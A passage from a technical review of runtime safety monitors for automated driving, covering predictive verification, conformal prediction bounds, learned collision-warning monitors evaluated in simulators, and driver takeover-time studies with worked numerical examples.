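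Sideways movement causes more trouble because a car accelerating sideways at only 2 m/s² can move 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in 1.9 seconds. A monitor that raises an alarm for every possible violation within three seconds would therefore raise one for almost any car alongside in the next lane. Aurandt, Jones and colleagues note in *Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that a computer cannot calculate the complete set of reachable states in real time, so engineers either calculate it beforehand or use a larger approximation, and that the results are too conservative. A designer can shrink the set by assuming that other drivers stay in their lanes, but the proof then no longer covers a driver who swerves.

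### Several plausible futures and a deadline

Aurandt and colleagues instead have the monitor predict a limited number of plausible behaviours. A car at a junction might stop, go straight on or turn left, and the monitor checks the specification against a separate prediction for each. They call this multimodal prediction.

Their monitor also has a deadline for each verdict, which the designer sets according to how much time the fallback needs. If a car needs three seconds to stop and the monitor runs ten times a second, the verdict on any moment must be ready 30 steps earlier. At each step, the monitor first checks whether everything it has observed settles the verdict. If not, it extends all the predictions one step at a time until the verdict is clear. For the rule "never touch another car", it can stop at the first predicted contact.

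In the simplest version, a condition counts as true only if it holds in every predicted future. The designer can instead require it to hold with a given probability, such as 95%. To calculate this probability over a period, the monitor multiplies the probabilities for the individual steps, which is correct only if the steps are independent, and in traffic they are not. If a behaviour with a 5% probability leads to overlapping cars for ten steps in a row, the chance of no contact is 95%, but the multiplication gives 60%. A monitor with a 90% threshold would therefore raise an alarm even though its predictions meet the threshold.

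The researchers prove that the monitor delivers its verdict by the deadline and that the verdict is correct for the predicted futures. They do not prove that the real future is among the predicted ones.

Their experiments mainly measured computing time. In a simulated race between two one-tenth-scale cars, the monitored car had no information about how its opponent chose its path, so it predicted the opponent's movements by trying random speeds and steering angles. The monitor had to give its verdict 0.75 seconds ahead, to leave time to brake. A small computer of the kind such a car carries could predict 216 futures, each 1.5 seconds long, within the 50 milliseconds available per step. But random inputs are a crude model of another driver, and the researchers acknowledge that the best predictors are more accurate.

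They then tested six neural networks on recordings of real traffic in Miami and Pittsburgh. Each network used two seconds of movement to predict six possible three-second futures for each vehicle. In 12.5% to 16.2% of cases, depending on the network, none of the six ended within two metres of the vehicle's true position. None of the networks could process 16 vehicles on the small computer within 100 milliseconds, and most needed a desktop graphics processor. For a single vehicle, the fastest took 37.8 milliseconds, 55 times as long as the random method with the same number of futures.

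### Scoring the distance from a violation

Prediction errors of this size are tolerable if the monitor knows how large they tend to be and leaves enough room for them. For this it needs a number that shows how close the car is to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic provides one. It is a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. The rule that the gap must be at least two metres throughout the next three seconds is

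$$G_{[0,3]}(\text{gap} \geq 2)$$

where $G$ means "always". Its score, known as robustness, is the smallest margin during that period:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \leq t \leq 3} \bigl(\text{gap}(t) - 2\bigr)$$

If the gap shrinks to 3.2 metres at its narrowest, the score is 1.2. If it shrinks to 1.4 metres, the score is −0.6 and the car has broken the rule. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its score is the lower of their two scores, and with "or" it is the higher. "Eventually" takes the highest score over the period. The language can express rules such as "a car that drifts from the centre of its lane must return within five seconds". A rule that combines metres with kilometres per hour needs scaling, because otherwise the lower score may only reflect the choice of units.

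### Conformal prediction

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, combined this score with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Their direct method has four steps:

1. Record many runs of the system. Train the predictor on some of them and set the others aside for calibration.
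2. Stop each calibration run at the same moment, predict the rest and calculate the predicted score. Subtract the actual score. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With $K$ calibration runs and an accepted error rate $\delta$, take the error at position $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the bound $C$.
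4. On a new run, raise an alarm unless the predicted score is greater than $C$.

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, $p$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.5 metres and the monitor predicts a smallest gap of 3.2 metres, it can rely on only 1.7 metres. If the rule requires a gap of at least two metres, the monitor raises an alarm, even though the predicted gap satisfies the rule.

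The bound holds because, if the new run comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all 100. The chance that it is among the five largest is therefore 5%. This also holds for a poor predictor, but its larger errors lead the monitor to raise more alarms. The number of calibration runs limits how low the error rate can be set. A finite bound requires at least 19 runs at 5% and 999 at 0.1%.

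Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which sets a separate bound on the predicted state at each future step and then takes the worst case within those bounds. This lets an engineer see which part of a rule is at risk and when. But the method has to divide the accepted error rate among the steps, which makes the monitor more cautious and increases the number of calibration runs it needs. With 200 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 runs.

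Tests of the direct method used the driving simulator CARLA, with a car going round a long left-hand bend, 200 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%. One rule limited how far the car could stray from the centre of its lane, and the other required a prompt return after a smaller deviation. Each rule was tested with two lane-keeping controllers, giving four tests of 100 runs each. The prediction error stayed within the bound in 95, 95, 98 and 92 runs. The result of 92 does not contradict the guarantee, since chance alone would produce 92 or fewer more than one time in ten. In each test, at most two runs broke the rule without an alarm, but none of these counts measures false alarms.

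### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all runs of the same kind as the calibration runs, and over the random choice of the calibration runs themselves. Suppose 5% of a car's trips and 5% of the calibration runs take place in fog. If the prediction were outside the bound on every foggy trip but within it on all the others, the guarantee would still hold, even though it would give passengers in fog no protection.

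The guarantee also allows a monitor to miss every violation if violations are rare enough, because it only limits the share of all runs that end in a violation without an alarm. If 2% of runs end in a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets a 5% limit. Crashes are far rarer, so they need a much lower limit. If one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, the method needs at least 10,000 calibration runs to rule out a monitor that never raises an alarm, and many more to guarantee an alarm before most crashes.

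Finally, the calculation applies to one check at a fixed moment in the run. A car that checks ten times a second makes many predictions during a trip, so the chance that at least one is too optimistic can be well above 5%.

### When the road differs from the calibration runs

If conditions change, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each position in the ranking. Suppose engineers calibrate the monitor in clear weather, where 95% of errors are at most 1.5 metres. In fog, the car detects other vehicles later and predicts their movements less accurately, so perhaps only 80% of errors are within 1.5 metres. The monitor still uses the 1.5-metre bound, but 20% of errors now exceed it instead of 5%. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift.

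The monitor itself can cause a shift. Engineers normally record the calibration runs with the monitor off, because they need to see what happens without intervention. These runs are a fair comparison until the monitor raises its first alarm on the road, because it has changed nothing before then. Once the car brakes, it travels more slowly than the cars in the calibration runs did at that point, and the driver behind reacts to it, so the guarantee does not cover later predictions. Recording new runs with the monitor on helps only until someone changes the bound, because the car then brakes at different moments.

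Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extended the method to conditions that differ from the calibration runs by no more than a known amount, $\varepsilon$. They mention weather and traffic as possible causes, as well as the difference between a simulator and the real world. One way to measure the amount is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, their formulas reduce to a change in the position of the bound:

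$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1 - \delta + \varepsilon) \rceil$$

In the example with 99 runs, allowing for a shift of up to 2% moves the bound from the 95th smallest error to the 97th. If that error is 2.1 metres, a predicted gap of 3.2 metres guarantees an actual gap of only 1.1 metres. Allowing for a 4% shift requires the 99th, the largest error on record. At 5% there is no finite bound, and more calibration runs would not help, because the permitted shift equals the allowed error rate.

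The value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to know. A fleet that drives in unfamiliar fog on 2% of its trips, and otherwise in the conditions of the calibration runs, has a shift of at most 2%. But for a single trip already in fog, the shift may be close to 100%, and no adjustment of this kind will help. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm and illustrated it with a simulated aircraft whose altitude varied more than it had in calibration. Neither test shows how large the shift would be for a car in changing weather.

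*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same approach to rules about space as well as time. It compares predicted and actual scores on the calibration runs, then lowers the predicted score on a new run by a bound that allows for the shift. In their risk estimates, described earlier, Skurka and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem by giving each transition in a model a range of probabilities. Both methods require someone to decide in advance how much conditions on the road may differ from those in the calibration runs or the model.

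### Correcting the plan

An automated car plans its movements several seconds ahead, so a monitor can also check the plan. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo, an open-source automated driving system. REDriver combines Apollo's planned path with its predictions for other road users and traffic lights, and scores the result against Chinese traffic laws written in a language based on signal temporal logic. If the score is at or below a threshold, REDriver changes the plan before it reaches the part of Apollo that controls the car.

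REDriver finds the earliest step at which the score falls below a threshold, calculates which quantity, such as speed or position, would raise the score most for a given change, and adjusts that quantity. In an example from the paper, the car is due to be 8.15 metres from a stop line after six seconds and just past it after eight, when the light will be red. The score at six seconds is 6.15, below the threshold of 10, so REDriver moves the car's planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres. A separate check handles commands that are not part of the path, such as switching on fog lights.

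Sun and colleagues prove that each correction raises a smoothed version of the plan's score, but not that the car can follow the new plan. In the example, the program leaves the other positions unchanged, so the car would have to average 1.7 m/s for two seconds and then 8.3 m/s for the next two. In practice Apollo keeps updating its plan, and the average correction in the experiments was less than a metre.

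The researchers tested the program in simulated situations designed in earlier work to make Apollo break the law. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied with the law on traffic lights.

| Situation | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

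With a threshold of 0, REDriver corrected a plan only once the plan already broke the rule, which was often too late. At 1.0, it also changed many lawful plans. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of corrected plans from under 4% to 43%, and compliance fell sharply. The best setting was between 0.6 and 0.9, but the researchers could identify it only by running the same situations with every threshold. At the T-junction, heavy traffic often made Apollo issue a stop command, which overrides any planned path, so the corrections had less effect.

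At the double-lined and single-direction junctions, Apollo broke the law by stopping at a green light when it could have driven on safely, and REDriver made it continue. The average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. Compliance here therefore does not mean fewer crashes. REDriver succeeded with seven of the 14 rules tested, where success meant that more than half the runs complied. The researchers attribute the seven failures to the simulator, which lacked features such as working fog lights.

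Checking a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and at most 12, so the method is fast enough to use in a car. But REDriver assumes that the sensor data is accurate. If Apollo fails to detect a car parked in the fog, a plan that runs into it can receive a good score.

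## Simulation experiments with learned monitors

A monitor can learn from examples which observations tend to come shortly before a collision, without having to forecast the path of every vehicle. This requires many collisions, and researchers produce them in a simulator because nobody can stage thousands of them on a road.

In a simulator, researchers can record the exact moment of every collision and, with fixed random seeds, repeat the same run with the monitor on and off. But they also choose which situations to simulate, and therefore how often cars collide. In the collision experiments described below, between about a quarter and three quarters of the runs end in a crash. Real cars crash far less often, so the experiments cannot show what share of alarms would be correct on the road. Simulated sensors also have only the faults that someone has programmed into them, so the monitor is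 not tested on images from a dirty lens, for example, unless someone has modelled the dirt.

### Learning from the monitor's errors

In 2022 Torfah and colleagues, who also proposed the behavioural ODD described earlier, developed a method for learning a monitor without looking inside the driving system. Cluitmans describes and uses a variation of it, which has four steps:

1. Engineers describe a family of situations in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. The description gives probabilities for the positions and behaviour of the cars, and the simulator draws a different run from it each time.
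2. A program cuts each recorded run into short windows and labels each window by whether the car violates the specification at the prediction horizon.
3. A learning algorithm trains a classifier on the labelled windows. This classifier is the first monitor.
4. The simulator runs new situations with the monitor switched on, and a program compares the alarms with what happened. Each missed violation or false alarm is a counterexample. Engineers add the counterexamples to the training data and return to step 3, until the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

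Most windows from random runs add little to the monitor's training, because the parked car is far away and any classifier gets them right. Errors tend to occur when safe and dangerous windows look alike, so those examples are more useful. The method also helps when an operating condition is hard or expensive to measure, because the monitor can learn from what the car does measure. Torfah and colleagues applied the method to a case study in automated driving, generating their runs with Scenic and the analysis toolkit VerifAI.

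Step 4 can go wrong if the alarm also applies the brakes. After a correct alarm the car stops, no collision follows, and the program labels the window as safe. Retraining on that window would teach the monitor not to raise the alarm next time. Cluitmans's monitor braked the car during these runs, and the thesis describes no way of keeping such windows out of the training data. Recording the alarms without braking would avoid the problem.

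### Three encounters with a parked car

Cluitmans ran the experiments on a laptop, with a simulated car that followed its lane using a simple algorithm. The monitor was a decision tree that used half a second of observations to predict whether the car would be in contact with a parked car one second later. If it predicted contact, the car braked.

In the first scenario, meant to check that the method works at all, the parked car stands ahead of the moving one, either in the same lane or in another. Cluitmans arranged the runs so that the cars collide if and only if they share a lane, and gave the monitor this lane information as input. In the second scenario, the program places both cars at random on lane centrelines. The monitor no longer receives the lane information, and the moving car may drift into another lane. In the third, the moving car starts in a parking space behind the parked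 car and has to steer out around it.

For each scenario, the simulator produced 2,000 new runs in each of 50 learning cycles. The program retrained the whole tree in every cycle instead of adjusting the old one.

| Scenario | Collisions without a monitor | Collisions with the final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane known | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% |
| 2. Random lanes | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
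| 3. Leaving a parking space | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

The final monitor prevented about 93% of the collisions in the second scenario and 85% in the third. In the first scenario, a single test of whether the cars shared a lane was enough to prevent every collision.

Unnecessary alarms were much more common in the third scenario than in the second. In the third scenario, 74.13% of runs had an alarm, but only 35.48% of runs would have ended in a collision without one. Between 52% and 59% of the runs with an alarm would therefore have ended safely anyway. The exact share depends on how many of the collisions that still happened also had an alarm that came too late. In the second scenario, the share was between 4% and 11%.

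Every remaining collision counted as a late alarm in Cluitmans's sense, because there was no alarm one second before contact. Braking prevented the crash whenever the alarm came at least one second ahead, but whether one second is enough depends on the car's speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² with no delay can stop in time with one second's warning at up to 12 m/s (43 km/h), but at 30 m/s it would need 2.5 seconds.

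More training did not always produce a better monitor. In the second scenario, the collision rate fell almost to zero after about 20 cycles, when the tree suddenly grew by about 70 nodes. In the third, the tree grew from 213 nodes to 415, and in some late cycles the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run. Cluitmans judges that this monitor was better overall near the start, when its collision and alarm rates were both fairly low.

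One reason is that each test in the tree uses a single quantity. Suppose a collision follows whenever the distance in metres is smaller than the closing speed in metres per second. No single limit on distance or on speed expresses this rule, so the tree must approximate it with a staircase of separate limits. Each further limit is learned from fewer examples, and the tree begins to fit chance patterns in the training data. Cluitmans suggests trying random forests, which combine many trees, or neural networks. Giving the tree the ratio of distance to speed as an input would also help with this rule.

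The rates in the table may overstate how well the monitor performs, because Cluitmans measured them on the runs used to train the first version, which stayed in the training data for later versions. The 2,000 new runs in each cycle were a fairer test. For the third scenario, they suggest a worse result than the table does, since the alarm rate in some late cycles was close to 100%.

### Earlier monitors without crash examples

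A monitor can also learn from normal driving alone, as SelfOracle does. Stocco and colleagues published this system in 2020. Its neural network compresses each sensor input and then tries to reconstruct the original. The network is trained on ordinary images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. ThirdEye, a 2022 system from some of the same researchers, instead uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output.

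Monitors that flag unusual scenes can be trained without crash data, but an unusual scene may be harmless, and a car can crash in a familiar one. *MarMot* (2023) needs no training. It alters the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks whether it does. For example, mirroring a camera image from left to right should reverse the steering command. If the new command is very different from the reversed one, the driving network is probably unreliable in this scene. The check can show that something may be wrong, but it can't predict whether or when the car will leave its lane.

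Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, predicted the violation itself. One of their two case studies was an aircraft that had to stay within five metres of a runway's centreline while taxiing, and the other was a lane-keeping car. For the aircraft, the safety metric is

$$y_t = |e_t| - 5$$

where $e_t$ is the distance from the centreline in metres at time $t$. A value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor receives the recent values of this metric, the recent outputs of the learned component and a description of the conditions, such as the angle of the sun. From these it forecasts a probability distribution for every step up to the horizon.

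Because missing a violation is so dangerous, the alarm depends on the unfavourable end of the forecast distribution. Suppose the median forecast for two seconds ahead is −1.2, well inside the limit, but there is a 5% chance of a value above 0.3, which is outside it. A monitor that used the 95th percentile would raise an alarm, while one that used the median would not.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks, using more than 7,500 hours of processor time. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which forecasts a whole sequence of values at once, was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations. Networks that forecast one step at a time use each result to calculate the next, so their errors can accumulate over a long horizon.

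The method needs no access to the learned component's internals, which suits a manufacturer that buys the component from a supplier. However, it needs the vehicle's true distance from the centreline as the vehicle moves. This value is exact in simulation, but a car on the road has to estimate it, and a one-metre error in its position can change the safety metric by a metre.

### Combining monitors and choosing controllers

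A single learned monitor will always make some errors, so Torfah and colleagues went on to combine several in 2023. As Cluitmans describes the method, they trained a group of decision trees on runs generated with Scenic, then combined the trees' outputs by majority vote or by a procedure that chose the action with the least estimated risk. Their driving example included a neural network that estimated the car's distance from the centre of its lane. The network was trained on 99,000 images taken in a limited range of weather and times of day.

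A majority vote among monitors can reduce errors if the monitors' errors are independent. When three such monitors are each wrong in 5% of windows, the majority is wrong in 0.7%, and with five monitors it is wrong in 0.1%. But if all of them rely on the same camera and fog misleads them together, the vote is wrong as often as each monitor alone. Decision trees trained on runs from one simulator are likely to share some errors too.

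Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, used the monitor to choose between driving controllers. Different controllers may drive well in different conditions, for example one in clear weather and another in heavy rain. Averaging their steering commands would mix the good command with the bad ones. The monitor instead estimates, for each controller $c$, the probability that it will violate the specification in the current conditions $\xi$:

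$$P(\text{violation} \mid c, \xi) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_c^{\top} \xi}}$$

Here $\xi$ is a list of numbers describing the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to other road users, and $\theta_c$ is a list of weights that the program learns for that controller. The monitor selects the controller with the lowest estimated probability of a violation. If even that probability is too high, the monitor switches to a slower fail-safe controller, as in the Simplex design. With a limit of 5%, for instance, it would switch if the best controller had an estimated 8% probability of a violation.

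The program learns the weights by trying controllers in simulated conditions. Each time, it tests the combination of controller and conditions about which its current estimate is most uncertain, rather than a random one. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that the gap between the chosen controller and the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of trials. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 reduces this bound by a factor of about 2.4. The proof assumes that the formula above describes the real probabilities. The gap is also relative to the best available controller, so if every controller fails half the time in fog, the gap is zero but the car is still unsafe.

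The experiments used the CARLA simulator and 15 camera-based controllers. In one task the car had to stay in its lane, and in a second, urban task it also had to avoid cars and pedestrians. Each test consisted of 500 runs. When every controller had learned in different conditions, averaging their commands violated the specification in more than half the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the urban ones. Choosing one controller instead raised the success rate by around 30%, even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe, and allowing up to 30% needless switches to it, the success rate reached at most 80% for lane keeping and 70% in the urban task.

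When all the controllers had been trained in the full range of conditions, simple averaging in the lane-keeping task worked slightly better than choosing one controller, unless the monitor could use the fail-safe. In the urban task, choosing a controller still worked better. The choice also depends on what the monitor can observe. In a smaller test with four controllers, the monitor often failed to distinguish heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset, but this did little harm because the controllers for those two conditions drove about equally well.

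Choosing the trials carefully mattered in the urban task. A neural network trained on random trials eventually achieved a higher success rate than the formula above, but at that point about 47% of its decisions were needless switches to the fail-safe, compared with none for the formula. The fail-safe was partly artificial because it relied on CARLA's built-in lane following, which gets the lane's position from the simulator, and a real car can't do that.

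These monitors respond to current conditions and do not forecast how the conditions will change. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave prediction to later work and report no lead times, so their results concern the choice of fallback more than the timing of an alarm.

### Searching for what the monitor misses

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) predicted collisions, like Cluitmans, but with a much more complete driving system. They connected Apollo, which REDriver also monitored, to CARLA. Apollo processed simulated camera, lidar and radar data itself, so its perception could make mistakes. Many earlier tests had skipped perception and given Apollo the true positions of other vehicles.

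The monitor reads messages from four parts of Apollo. These messages contain the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. A small neural network combines the last five sets of messages, covering a quarter of a second, into a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds. Each calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

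In the highway scenario, six other vehicles follow, overtake, cut in and brake suddenly. In the junction scenario, the car crosses while five vehicles turn or cross its path. The researchers randomly varied the vehicles' speeds, positions and timing. They trained the monitor on one set of runs and tested it on others. They did not let the monitor brake during testing, so every collision still happened and they could measure the true lead time.

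They compared it with time-to-collision, the RSS rules and an autoencoder inspired by SelfOracle. They set each monitor's threshold on separate runs, aiming for alarms in 5% of the moments with no collision in the next three seconds. The table instead gives the number of runs with at least one alarm, calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Highway collisions with an alarm (of 25) | Safe highway runs with an alarm (of 50) | Junction collisions with an alarm (of 99) | Safe junction runs with an alarm (of 33) |
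|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0 | Not given | 99 | 33 |
| RSS | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| EvoEye, first version | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| EvoEye, first version, aiming for 1% | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |

EvoEye's first version raised an alarm before almost every collision, but also in 42 of the 50 highway runs without a collision. These runs lasted about 22 seconds on average, and the monitor makes 20 predictions a second, so even a 5% error rate per prediction can cause a false alarm in most runs. The stricter setting reduced the number of junction runs with false alarms from 26 to four, but the monitor then missed about a third of the collisions. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer alarms than these runs, which the researchers designed to be dangerous, but a car still could not brake hard at every alarm.

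At the junction, time-to-collision detected every collision only because it raised an alarm in every run. It recognised 35.0% of the individual moments in the three seconds before a collision, compared with 64.8% for EvoEye's first version and 23.4% for the autoencoder. On the highway, EvoEye's first version recognised 48.9% of these moments and the autoencoder 11.1%.

The EvoEye and autoencoder networks received the same messages from Apollo, but only EvoEye had learned from labelled collisions. The autoencoder had seen only collision-free driving, so it could detect unusual situations but not whether they were dangerous. This difference shows what has improved since SelfOracle, but the comparison is not a direct test of SelfOracle, which uses sensor inputs instead of internal messages.

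The second part of EvoEye looks for the monitor's weak points. After each simulated run $x$, the program calculates the average prediction error

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions in the run, $\hat{y}_i$ is the monitor's score, and $y_i$ is 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 if not. A run in which the car crashes but the monitor had warned of it throughout has a low error, and so does a calm run without alarms.

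The program then picks an earlier run and checks the errors of other runs with similar settings. If those errors are large or differ a lot from one another, it is likely to try a new run with similar settings. Otherwise it tends to try settings from elsewhere in the full range. After every 20 runs it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. This resembles the counterexample loop of Torfah and colleagues, except that errors now also determine which situations to simulate next. All of this happens in the simulator, not on the road.

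To test the search, Cheng and colleagues gave three methods six hours each to collect extra training runs, and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the share of moments before a collision that the retrained monitor recognised, again with a target of 5% false alarms.

| How the extra runs were chosen | Highway | Junction | Highway, moments missed before | Junction, moments missed before |
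|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra runs | 48.9% | 64.8% | 0% | 0% |
| At random | 42.6% | 69.5% | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| By searching for collisions | 39.9% | 65.8% | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| By searching for the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 47.9% |

On the highway, extra training runs chosen at random or by searching for collisions made the monitor worse, while runs chosen by searching for the monitor's errors improved it. A search for collisions can keep producing crashes that the monitor already predicts. After the best search, the monitor still missed more than two thirds of the highway moments it had missed before. The same search did not improve the autoencoder on the highway and improved it only a little at the junction, so the choice of data helps only if the monitor can learn from it.

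The tests cover two traffic situations and one driving system. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce real sensors and traffic.

### How far ahead a learned monitor can warn

EvoEye's median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction. At the junction, time-to-collision gave 1.1 seconds of warning and the autoencoder gave 3.7 seconds, though the autoencoder missed 17 of the 99 collisions. By the earlier formula, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at up to about 7 m/s can stop before a stationary obstacle with a lead time of 1.1 seconds, and one travelling at up to about 28 m/s can do so with 2.8 seconds.

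The 4.2-second figure should be treated with some caution. The monitor had learned to predict collisions within three seconds, so at least half its highway warnings came at moments that the researchers had labelled as safe. Some of these warnings may have been early signs of real danger. Others may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash, which is quite possible because the monitor also raised an alarm in 84% of the safe runs. Cheng and colleagues make the same objection to the RSS monitor, whose three highway detections all came at moments labelled as safe.

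The horizon also changes what a detection rate measures. At the junction, time-to-collision raised an alarm before every crash but flagged only 35% of the moments in the last three seconds. A monitor that typically warns 1.1 seconds ahead can cover only about 37% of a three-second period. With a one-second horizon, the same alarms would have had a much higher detection rate without giving the driver or the brakes any more time.

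Few of these studies tested more than one horizon. Cluitmans used one second and EvoEye used three, the upper end of the range that earlier work considered useful for preventing a crash. Sharifi and colleagues varied the horizon, and recommend the Temporal Fusion Transformer when it equals the minimum reaction time, the shortest time in which the system or a person can respond. A horizon that short leaves no margin, because the alarm is late if the monitor detects the danger even one step after it comes within the horizon.

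The clearest comparison is still Henzinger and colleagues' experiment with simulated racing cars. Doubling the horizon on planned paths hardly affected detection but multiplied false alarms by about seven. Their monitor extrapolated movements and did not learn from crashes, so a learned monitor may lose accuracy at a different rate as the horizon grows. To measure that rate, researchers would have to train and test the same monitor at several horizons on the same runs, and count both the collisions it warned of in time and the safe runs it interrupted.

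## Driver studies and regulations: how much warning a person needs

An alarm three seconds before a collision gives automatic brakes enough time to stop a car travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road. A driver who is reading a message needs longer. If the driver takes five seconds to respond, the car covers 150 metres before braking begins and another 75 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The earlier formula then gives a required warning time of 7.5 seconds, or ten seconds on a slippery road.

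### How takeover experiments work

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. Most participants also do something else, such as reading, texting or watching a film. The car then issues a takeover request, for example because a lane is blocked or lane markings are missing. The request is usually a sound, often with a visual signal and sometimes with a vibration. Researchers measure the time from the request until the participant first brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. Many count turning the steering wheel by two degrees, or pressing the brake pedal to 10% of its range, as the first intervention.

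The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the collision, or to the point where the system can no longer drive. For a collision, it is the same as the lead time. Some researchers also assess the quality of the takeover, for example by how hard the driver brakes or how close the car comes to a collision.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range comes from experimental design. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. The 2.72-second mean therefore describes a typical experiment, not how fast people can respond.

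### What makes drivers slower

Some studies compared two conditions while keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much each condition changed the average takeover time.

| Condition | Compared with | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 s |
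| Visual task, hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request | No request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration | Visual request only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

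They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which the effects multiply. For an urgent request with a sound, made to a driver who is doing a visual task, part of the model reduces to

$$T = 2.15 \times e^{\,0.231h + 0.182r}$$

Here $T$ is the average takeover time in seconds, $h$ is 1 if the driver is holding a device, and $r$ is 1 if the driver has to take other road users into account. Both $h$ and $r$ are otherwise 0. A driver with a phone in hand and traffic alongside would take 3.25 seconds on average. The same driver would take about 5.2 seconds if the situation were not urgent.

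Drivers take longer to take control when they have more time because they don't need to hurry. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues quote the average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. The last column below applies these averages to a car that is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and brakes at 6 m/s² once the driver takes over.

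| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 15.2 m/s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 14.1 m/s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | No impact |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | No impact |

Increasing the warning from three to four seconds hardly helps, because drivers then intervene almost a second later. With six seconds of warning, the average driver can stop in time.

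Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment without time pressure. They asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to take over when the car prompted them. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an article in the engineering magazine Eureka. The slowest driver's car would have travelled about 800 metres before the driver took control. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they were reading. A car approaching its motorway exit has to prompt drivers early enough for those who take 25 seconds, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone needs that long in an emergency.

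### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A car that allows only the average takeover time gives too little time to every driver who needs longer. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which describes Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, therefore advises designers to look at the range of times as well as the average.

Takeover times are skewed by a few very long ones. The mean was about 12% higher than the median in 14 studies that reported both. The values below assume a car travelling at 30 m/s and a lognormal distribution, a common model for response times, with this mean-to-median ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds. The lead time includes braking at 6 m/s².

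| Drivers who respond in time | Takeover time | Distance before braking | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the mean) | 2.7 s | 82 m | 5.2 s |
| 95% | 5.3 s | 160 m | 7.8 s |
| 99% | 7.4 s | 223 m | 9.9 s |
| 99.9% | 10.7 s | 322 m | 13.2 s |

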